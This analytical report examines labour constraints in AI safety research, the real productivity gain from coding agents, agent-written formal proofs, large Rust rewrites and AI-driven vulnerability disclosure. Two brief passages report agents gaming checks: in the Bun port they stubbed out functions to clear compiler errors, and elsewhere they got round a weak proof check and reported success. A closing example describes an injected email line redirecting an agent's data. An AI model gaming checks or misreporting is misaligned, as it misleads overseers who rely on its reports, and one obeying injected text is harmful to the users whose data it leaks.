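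This evidence shows that generalists are hard to find, but scarcity alone does not make them the binding constraint. Kairos and Constellation rely on their own hiring experience and on conversations with about 30 senior people, and they run a programme that trains generalists. Comparing how much similar research groups produced after hiring either a good programme manager or another researcher would give stronger evidence. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), the residency has already led to M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, so training generalists may help with the shortage that Chaver describes.

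### What an unfilled post shows

Many posts stay open for months even though hundreds of people apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for one post in special projects. If qualified people are rare, most of those applicants must have been unsuitable, and some employers say they were. They describe applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs, and others with impressive records who did poorly in work trials.

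Yet one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who seemed qualified to go forward. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of five or fewer from Kairos and Constellation, unless their standards differ. Employers may also fail to recognise ability. Some screen for attendance at the community's events or familiarity with its vocabulary, and a manager with 15 years in government is unlikely to have either. In one work trial, a candidate whose background seemed a poorer match did better than expected. Most of the interviewees were still trying to get into the field, so they had reason to blame the selection process, but three organisations admitted that they have trouble judging credentials from outside it.

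Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad appointment. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Such caution makes more sense where supervisors are scarce, because a weak recruit takes up their limited time. In other cases, employers lack the money or permission to hire. Teichman found that internal headcount limits stopped some larger organisations from taking on more people, even though they had the capacity. If nobody has worked out what a new security team should build, as with parts of Chaver's list, filling its posts will not make up for the lack of a plan.

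Employers could test these explanations by trying out more people for short periods. Some employers told Teichman that four-week work trials would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as the longer fellowships do. If many of the people they now reject did well, the problem would be how employers judge applicants. If nearly all of them failed, skilled people would be scarce. If they did well but only with constant help, supervision would be in short supply.

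More applicants can make a shortage of supervisors worse. Hiring staff spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, so reading 670 of them takes about six to 56 hours. If the senior researchers who supervise recent recruits also read the applications, a popular vacancy can take them away from supervision for more than a week before the first interview.

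## How much labour coding and research agents add

A laboratory that cannot fill a research post can still start a hundred AI agents in an afternoon. The amount of researcher labour they add depends on how much human work they replace, and their running time is a poor measure of that.

Suppose a hundred agents each run for ten hours, on jobs that would also take a researcher ten hours each. That looks like 1,000 hours of extra labour. But if half of the results are too poor to use, the rest replace only 500 human hours. If a fifth of the usable results repeat what another agent has already found, 400 hours remain. Somebody also has to check all hundred results to find the good ones, which at two hours each takes 200 hours. The agents have added 200 hours of effective labour, a fifth of the time they ran. In general, the number of hours that n jobs add is

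n[q(1 − d)h − c]

Here h is the time a person would need for each job, q is the fraction of results that are usable, d is the fraction of usable results that are duplicates, and c is the human time needed to set up and check each job. If c were five hours instead of two, the laboratory would lose 100 hours by using the agents.

Counting the hours an agent runs can also understate how much labour it adds. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent does five hours of human work in one hour, it adds more than one hour of labour as long as a person can check the work in less than four hours.

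Low quality is often the largest deduction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Work below that standard can still make a helpful draft, but the time somebody spends repairing it counts towards c. Agents also do jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. An agent that draws fifty extra charts may do work that would take a person two days, yet save the researcher no time.

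### From faster coding to a faster project

Coding is only one part of a research project. If a project takes one unit of time and a share s of it becomes k times faster, that share now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s. The project as a whole becomes

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a project of 100 hours in which agents make coding ten times faster.

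| Step | Hours before | Hours with coding ten times faster | Hours if review also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for runs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Design and interpretation | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Review | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 79 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

Review time might double because the agents produce more code and results that somebody has to read. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast, or 1.33 times as fast if review time doubled. The agents save 36 hours of coding, so if review grew from 15 hours to more than 51, the project would take longer than it would without them.

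The benefit of speeding up a step further depends on its share of the remaining time. Coding now takes 4 of 64 hours, so cutting coding time by another 1% would shorten the project by only about 0.06%. Speeding up design and interpretation would now help most, or review if review time has doubled.

Waiting delays a project but uses no labour if the researcher can work on something else in the meantime. Counting only the researcher's working hours, the project takes 80 hours without the agents and 44 with them. The agents therefore let a researcher complete 1.82 times as many projects in the same working time, or 1.36 times as many if review time doubles.

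This arithmetic helps to interpret reports that a laboratory writes far more code than before. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. In the example, that limit is 1.67 times the original output if each finding needs a fixed amount of code. A laboratory that wrote five times as much code would have to be using more code per finding. Some of the extra code might be worthwhile, such as additional controls for an experiment, so the formula can understate the gain when researchers change how they work. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the model behind the argument.

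### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, a rate METR (2026) confirmed in January with a larger set of tasks.

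A horizon of 27 hours describes how difficult a task the agent can complete half the time, not how many hours a researcher saves by using it. The failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of task they have given the agent has to check its work every time.

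The human times also come from people new to each task, whom METR compares to freelancers or new hires. Somebody who already knew the project would usually finish sooner. The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

The estimates are less certain for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to test those models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks.

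A model's time horizon doesn't give the value of s or k in the speed-up formula. A longer horizon probably raises s, because researchers can hand over larger pieces of a project, but how much depends on what else the project involves. Some of that other work is still difficult for AI. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, an ordinary job in safety research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

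Data from inside AI companies also suggest that horizons are much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how one extrapolates, but they are far too large to ignore when estimating how much research an agent can do.

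### Trials of working with AI

Randomised trials measure the effect of AI help more directly. In METR's first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them 20% faster.

The developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys, even though today's tools are far better and the slowdown no longer applies. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little weight to a staff survey about the use of models, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

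METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those people most, their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not time tasks reliably when developers ran several agents at once. An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

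The latest trial avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

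The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Success on the task was also easy to measure, since a faster script is a better one. If the newer model made coding 1.8 times faster in the hundred-hour example and changed nothing else, the whole project would be about 1.22 times faster.

### More code, fewer releases

Studies of real companies and projects cover far more people than these trials, but researchers have less control over who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program.

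The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after that person started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

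The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's total number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company automated much of its review instead of doubling the time spent on it, as in the hundred-hour example. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody notices.

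The pattern is less clear in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits.

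*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affect both the code developers write and the software they release. It combined data on the AI use of more than 100,000 developers with their records on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when interactive agents were added, and by 180% when autonomous agents were added too. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a developer in real time led to 741% more lines of code, but only 65% more pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes, and 20% more releases.

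Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort (σ) at 0.25, which means AI work is a poor replacement for human work. If both inputs had equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula, ten times as much AI effort would raise output by only 26%, and a further increase would add almost nothing. Even the extra releases may overstate the benefit, because in four large app marketplaces the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use did not.

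### When the output is a finding

Research output is harder to measure than software releases because findings vary enormously in value. Researchers may learn less from ten papers that repeat one conclusion than from one failed experiment that ends a bad line of work. If agents doubled the number of safety papers, researchers might still learn nothing new, just as people did not spend more time on apps when there were more of them.

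The two output studies give some idea of how much agents can help with the coding part of research. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. Researchers often write new code for a single experiment, so they may gain more than engineers who maintain an old product. But researchers also spend time choosing questions and interpreting results, which neither study measured.

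The closest thing to a measurement of research output comes from capabilities research. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

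Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on how much labour these agents add. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

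Safety research at Anthropic may not have also doubled its pace. Progress in safety is harder to measure, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that this may make it harder to accelerate. They say it is unclear whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, and recommend that companies find out. Randomised trials would give the best evidence but take a lot of effort. Records of how safety researchers spend their time would be easier to collect, and would show what share of their work agents could speed up.

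### Separate workers or better-equipped researchers

How much a small field gains from agents also depends on whether they work separately or make its researchers more productive. In the additive model, agents work separately and progress is H + M, where H is the number of researchers and M is the number of researchers the agents' work replaces. In the multiplicative model, agents raise each researcher's productivity by a factor of g, and progress is gH.

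Suppose technical AI safety has 600 researchers, roughly McAleese's estimate, and a larger field has 6,000. If each field buys agent work worth 1,000 researchers, then under the additive model safety's labour nearly triples, from 600 to 1,600 researchers' worth, while the larger field's grows by only 17%. A small field can therefore catch up quickly if it can afford as many agents as the larger one.

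In the multiplicative model, with g at 1.5, safety rises to the equivalent of 900 researchers and the larger field to 9,000. Safety is still a tenth of the larger field's size, but the absolute gap has widened. Recruitment also matters more in this model, where losing 100 safety researchers would reduce progress by 17%, compared with 6% in the additive model.

The additive model treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, so σ is infinite. In the multiplicative model, progress is the product of researchers and the help they get from AI, and σ is 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which suggests that even the multiplicative model is too optimistic for software development in early 2026. With σ that low, extra agents soon stop raising output unless human effort grows with them, and a field with few people would reach that point early.

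Other evidence also suggests that the gains depend on who uses the tools. In the study by He and colleagues, the heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output between the first and ninth months, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may use AI more, so heavier use may not have caused the gain. Managers had the largest increase after adopting AI, about 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before. Senior safety researchers might likewise find time to run experiments again, although directing agents would leave them less time to supervise junior researchers.

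The additive model fits best where agents can check their own progress, as when they rewrite a large program and can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. On fuzzy tasks, the number of good researchers still limits how many agents a field can use.

Most fields will have some work of each kind, so progress will be gH + M, where H is the number of researchers, g is how much agents multiply their labour, and M is the labour of agents working separately. With 600 researchers, a g of 1.27 and separate agents equivalent to 200 researchers, safety would have the effective labour of 962 researchers. Hiring 100 more people would add 127 and doubling the separate agents would add 200, so the better option would depend on what each costs.

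## Secure software: known methods that took too much labour

Formal verification gives agents an unusually strict check on their own work, and for decades what it lacked most was affordable labour.

### How to prove a program correct

Verification needs a specification, a program, a proof and a proof checker. A toy program that shrinks text shows how they fit together. It replaces each run of identical letters with the run's length and the letter, so "aaab" becomes "3a 1b". A second program expands the result back into the original text.

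1. The specification is that expand(shrink(s)) = s for every text s.
2. The program works backwards from the end of the text. To add a letter c at the front, it looks at the first pair so far. If that pair has the letter c, the program raises its number by one. Otherwise it puts a new pair, 1c, in front.
3. The proof starts with the empty text, which shrinks to nothing and expands to nothing. Now suppose the rule holds for some text s. Adding c either raises a number by one or adds the pair 1c, and in both cases the expansion is c followed by s. The rule therefore holds for texts of any length.
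4. The engineer writes this argument in the language of a proof checker such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, which verifies every step.

A version that never merged letters would turn "aaab" into 1a 1a 1a 1b, which is twice as long. It would still satisfy the rule, because the rule does not limit length.

Real specifications have such gaps too. A tester used Claude to look for bugs in a file-compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean. According to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, but the tester found two bugs outside the proofs. One let an attacker put the program out of service, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every such proof assumes to be correct.

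The proof of the seL4 kernel works on the same principle but has four layers. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes them: an abstract specification of everything a user of the kernel can observe, a more detailed design, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. The engineers proved that each layer does only what the layer above it allows. This excludes whole families of attack, such as injecting code into the kernel. It doesn't show that the specified behaviour is what anyone wanted, so they also proved security properties of the specification itself, such as integrity, which means that no component can change data without permission.

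### Memory-safe languages

A less laborious method removes one class of flaws, memory errors, from any program without needing a written specification. In C, the programmer decides when to release a block of memory. In a use-after-free bug, part of the program keeps the old address and later writes to it, overwriting whatever the program has since stored there, such as a list of users' permissions. Writing past the end of a block does similar damage, and attackers can exploit both bugs to take control of a program.

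Rust, a newer language, gives each piece of memory one owner and releases it when the owner goes out of use. The compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could use a reference to memory after that memory has been released. Rust programs also check positions in a list as they run, and stop if one is out of range. The programmer can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", usually to call a library written in C.

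The compiler in effect proves one fixed theorem about memory for every program it accepts. It proves nothing else about the program, so a login page that accepts any password can be valid Rust.

### The price of seL4

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

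The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. At half a person-day per line, proving it correct would take 20 million person-days, or about 91,000 person-years. At $800 a day, the proof would cost $400 per line, or $16 billion in total. The main difficulty, even more than money, would have been the shortage of experts. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs, and 300 of them would need about three centuries.

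This estimate could be far too low. The seL4 researchers designed a small kernel to be verified, while Linux has many parts that run at once and share memory, which makes proofs much harder. If every part could affect every other, the effort might grow with the square of the program's size. Linux is about 4,600 times as large as seL4, so in that case a proof would take about 21 million times as much work. Linux also changes every day and has no complete specification to prove it against.

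It could equally be far too high, because nobody needs a proof of all 40 million lines. Much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have. Engineers can also put code they distrust behind a verified barrier. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing engineers did this on an unmanned helicopter. In 2013 a team of professional attackers took over the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed the aircraft. The engineers then split the software on its mission computer into compartments on top of seL4. They left the camera software running on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws. The attackers got full control of that Linux system during a flight in 2017, but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

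Proof was expensive even where it made sense. Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, but less than traditional certification of highly critical software.

### What agents did to the price

Proofs for seL4 were among the early targets. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combined a language model with a search over possible proof steps and proved up to 77.6% of the test theorems. Experts who worked with the system spent 71.1% less effort on writing proofs. If proof makes up four-fifths of the cost of a verified kernel, and design and code the rest, that saving would cut the total from five times the cost of ordinary engineering to about 2.2 times.

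That system needed special machinery around the model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better without it. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove one stage of a compiler correct. She wrote none of the proof herself, but she guided the agent and gave it as a template the proof of a related stage, which had taken experts several months.

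The largest job so far with published costs is the verification of xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The researchers sent 6,058 prompts, and Claude worked for 2,153 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. If each prompt took ten minutes of human thought, the prompts took about 1,000 hours in total, a little over half a working year. This is only loosely comparable to seL4's 20 person-years, because the seL4 researchers had fewer methods to build on and the two projects did not prove the same things. The subscription price also understates the cost of the computation. At the usual price of Claude Opus 4.6, the text the agents generated would alone have cost about $5,900.

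Most of the prompts were short orders to finish or repair a particular proof. In the long ones, the researchers made design decisions, telling the agents which abstraction to use or rejecting one the agents had proposed. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had earlier described a similar division of labour, with an agent completing difficult proof steps under a human "project manager".

Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, describes in *Lean Squad* (2026) a workflow in which agents study a program, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems across three real codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the theorems, because a theorem may be trivial, and if agents choose what to prove, possibly nobody has decided that it matters. If the code is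 in another language, the proof is about a Lean model of it, so a mistake in the model can hide a flaw in the code.

*Vero* (2026) tested agents on building whole programs with complete proofs, and 82 of 344 runs succeeded, about 24%. Successful and unsuccessful runs contained similar amounts of program code, but the successful ones had about twice as much proof. The agents settled on a program early. When a proof got stuck, they kept working on it instead of rewriting the program to make it easier to verify, which an experienced engineer might have done. Some were still writing when time ran out, and laboratories have since released stronger models, so today's success rate is probably higher.

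### Two large rewrites

Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig into Rust, a memory-safe language. Programmers manage memory themselves in Zig, and Bun kept having use-after-free bugs and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days.

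Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, one agent translated each file and two others looked for faults in the translation. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the new version when all the tests passed.

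The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At $800 a day each, they would have cost about $530,000, so the AI saved much more time than money. Bun belongs to Anthropic, and Sumner used one of its unreleased models, so his account is not impartial, but the code is in use, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

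GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious. GitHub rewrote its Copilot agent runtime, the software that manages an agent's sessions and tools, in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub of Microsoft led the project with support from a team. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that it took $120,000 of AI use and about three weeks of his own time. He thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The team ported one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. No human read all 800,000 lines, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

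GitHub's project is good evidence about the price of labour but weak evidence about security. The old version was written in TypeScript, which already manages memory automatically, and the team wanted a faster program that could be embedded in other software. Bun's rewrite did improve security, but neither team proved that its program was correct.

| | Port to a memory-safe language | Formal proof |
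|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An existing program and its tests | A written specification |
| What checks the result | The compiler for memory rules, tests for the rest | A proof checker |
| What it rules out | Memory corruption outside unsafe blocks | Any departure from the specification, if the assumptions hold |
| What can remain | Old mistakes in logic, and new ones that no test catches | Anything the specification leaves out |

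When agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust, they copied an old mistake that could make the program write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it corrupt memory. But the port also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One occurred because a necessary step was inside a debugging check. Zig carries out such a step in every version of a program, while Rust drops it from the version that users receive. In July, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust were still in unsafe blocks.

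A translation can come with a proof that it is faithful to the original program. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* generates the specification from the original, so nobody has to write one. AI models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. Such a proof would suit Bun better than tests, although a faithful translation still copies every mistake in the original.

Most old software is a harder case than Bun. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner worked faster than Microsoft's target, but he had thorough tests and knew the program intimately. A bank with forty-year-old software may have neither advantage.

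### Was labour the binding constraint?

Kleppmann, Syme and the formal-methods company Galois all expect agents to make proof far more common. If a shortage of labour was what held proof back, the old methods must already have worked, and seL4, CompCert and the helicopter are convincing evidence that they did. Klein and colleagues listed verified file systems and cryptographic code years before agents could write proofs.

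The hours of skilled work must also have been the reason the known methods were not used. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* gives "one stubborn reason" why verified software is rare, which is that people had to write the proofs by hand. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, agrees in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the obstacle "has always been cost". Kleppmann adds the complication that users, not developers, pay for most bugs. Suppose a proof costs $1 million and would save users $2 million but the developer only $100,000. If agents cut the price to $200,000, the developer still has no financial reason to buy the proof, but at $50,000 it does. Cheaper labour can therefore overcome the developer's weak incentive, but only if the proof costs less than the developer itself would save.

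The evidence that agents can do the work these proofs require is now strong, even allowing for the failures in *Vero*. Most of the objections are about the remaining question, whether software becomes more secure when proofs take less labour.

The most serious problem concerns specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote and verified a collection of security software. One program for encrypting data against quantum computers had a valid proof but was correct for only one choice of settings. Another assembled a cryptographic key in the wrong order and still passed every proof requirement. Only tests and human review of the specifications caught such faults. The agents also got round a weak check and reported success. The abstract of *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) argues that nobody needs to examine the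 compiler's verified code. Claude Code wrote both the code and the proofs, and the faults in the security software are a good reason to doubt that argument. The moderator of a compiler mailing list called the idea that it needs no tests "a wee bit aggressive".

Kleppmann expects specifications to become the next challenge, but he thinks writing one will be far quicker than writing a proof by hand. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent turned a mathematical proof from a paper into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139. Human reviewers left the proof steps to the checker and focused on whether the definitions and theorems matched the paper. At that price, 200,000 lines would cost about $14,000, compared with roughly $3.5 million for the seL4 proof at $800 per person-day. Even if a real kernel cost ten times as much per line, most of the cost would soon be paying people to decide what to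 prove.

Hardware is a different problem, because every proof assumes a model of the machine. The seL4 proofs that Klein and colleagues describe leave out the processor's caches, the start-up process and the time each step takes. Time matters because an attacker can guess a password letter by letter if the program takes longer to reject guesses whose first letters are right. Better models can close some of these gaps, and the xv6 project proved its kernel against a detailed formal description of the processor, but no proof covers a chip that differs from its description.

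Proofs also need upkeep, since a change to the program can break them. This was once a strong objection, but it is much weaker now because repairing a proof is the same kind of work as writing one, and the checker again catches mistakes.

Galois sees a shortage of tools. Its *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C language, of how memory behaves and of how tasks running at the same time interact. Engineers cannot simply combine a proof about a library under one description with a proof about the compiler under another, so they can verify every part of a system and still have no proof of the whole. Galois sells this kind of work, but the problem is real. The company thinks the necessary pieces exist and that AI can help finish and connect them, which would make this problem, too, mainly one of labour.

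People may also decline to use verified software. Kleppmann suspects that culture will soon limit verification more than technology does. The helicopter project is encouraging, because Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, though they were not experts in formal proof.

Finally, agents add to the code that needs securing, and maintainers already have flaws found by AI that they have not yet repaired. A company might write a million lines of code a year and verify 50,000 of them. If agents triple the amount of code and raise verification tenfold, the verified share grows from 5% to about 17%. Unverified code also grows, from 950,000 lines to 2.5 million, so the company is safer only if it verifies the lines that matter most.

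For a small, critical component with a clear purpose, labour was probably the main constraint until 2026, and the main constraint now is deciding what to prove. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust.

### What nobody can yet specify

Some specifications are hard to write only because they take a lot of work. For example, a web browser should never let one site read another site's stored passwords. Experts know what the exact rule should achieve, but it has many exceptions and would take them a long time to write. They would finish sooner if there were ten times as many of them.

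Other meanings of "secure" have no known specification. People also want a browser to protect them from a page that imitates their bank. Whether a page is deceptive depends on what its visitors will believe, and nobody knows how to state that as a property of the program. Klein and colleagues, who are otherwise very optimistic about proof, say that proof does not protect people who give away their passwords.

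An AI agent that handles email raises the same difficulty. Suppose a user asks it to send this month's invoices to the accountant, and one incoming message contains the sentence "the accountant has a new address". Sending the invoices there might help the user or might hand them to a thief, and the agent uses the same permitted command in both cases. Engineers could prove that the agent writes only to addresses on an approved list. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from writing to a real new accountant until somebody updated the list. The user actually wants the agent to send private data only where the user would approve of sending it. Agents can already write thousands of proofs, but to prove that this rule holds, they would first need a definition of what the user would approve of.

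## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities: how the limit moved

Proofs and rewrites can prevent flaws, but much of the software people depend on has had neither. Its owners still have to find and repair flaws one at a time, and in 2026 AI made finding them much faster. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were soon finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

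The open-source work comes close to a natural experiment, an event outside a researcher's control that changes one input and leaves the others roughly unchanged. One kind of labour became plentiful, but the number of maintainers didn't increase to match. The experiment is imperfect because many other people sent the same maintainers AI-written reports in the same months.

### From a candidate to an installed patch

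Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with a count for most of the steps between suspecting a flaw and removing it. These are the counts for 2 November 2026:

1. Candidate: a Claude model describes a possible flaw. There were 37,966 of these.
2. Triage: one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009.
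3. Report: Anthropic or one of the firms tells the project's maintainers in private. They had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects.
4. Acknowledgement: the maintainers reply, as they had to 3,635 reports.
5. Patch: the maintainers release a repaired version. They had done so for 629 flaws.
6. Installation: users update their copies. The dashboard has no figure for this step, and an attacker can still use the flaw on any computer that runs the old version.

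The count shrinks at every step, but each count is not always a subset of the one before. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had been checked by an outside firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to the maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. The 1,862 checked reports amount to 31% of the confirmed findings. Maintainers already knew about some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. Some maintainers also patch a flaw without replying, so the patched count can include flaws whose reports were not acknowledged.

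### Reports outran patches

The dashboard first appeared on 22 May. Coopersmith's message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) preserves its text from 23 May.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
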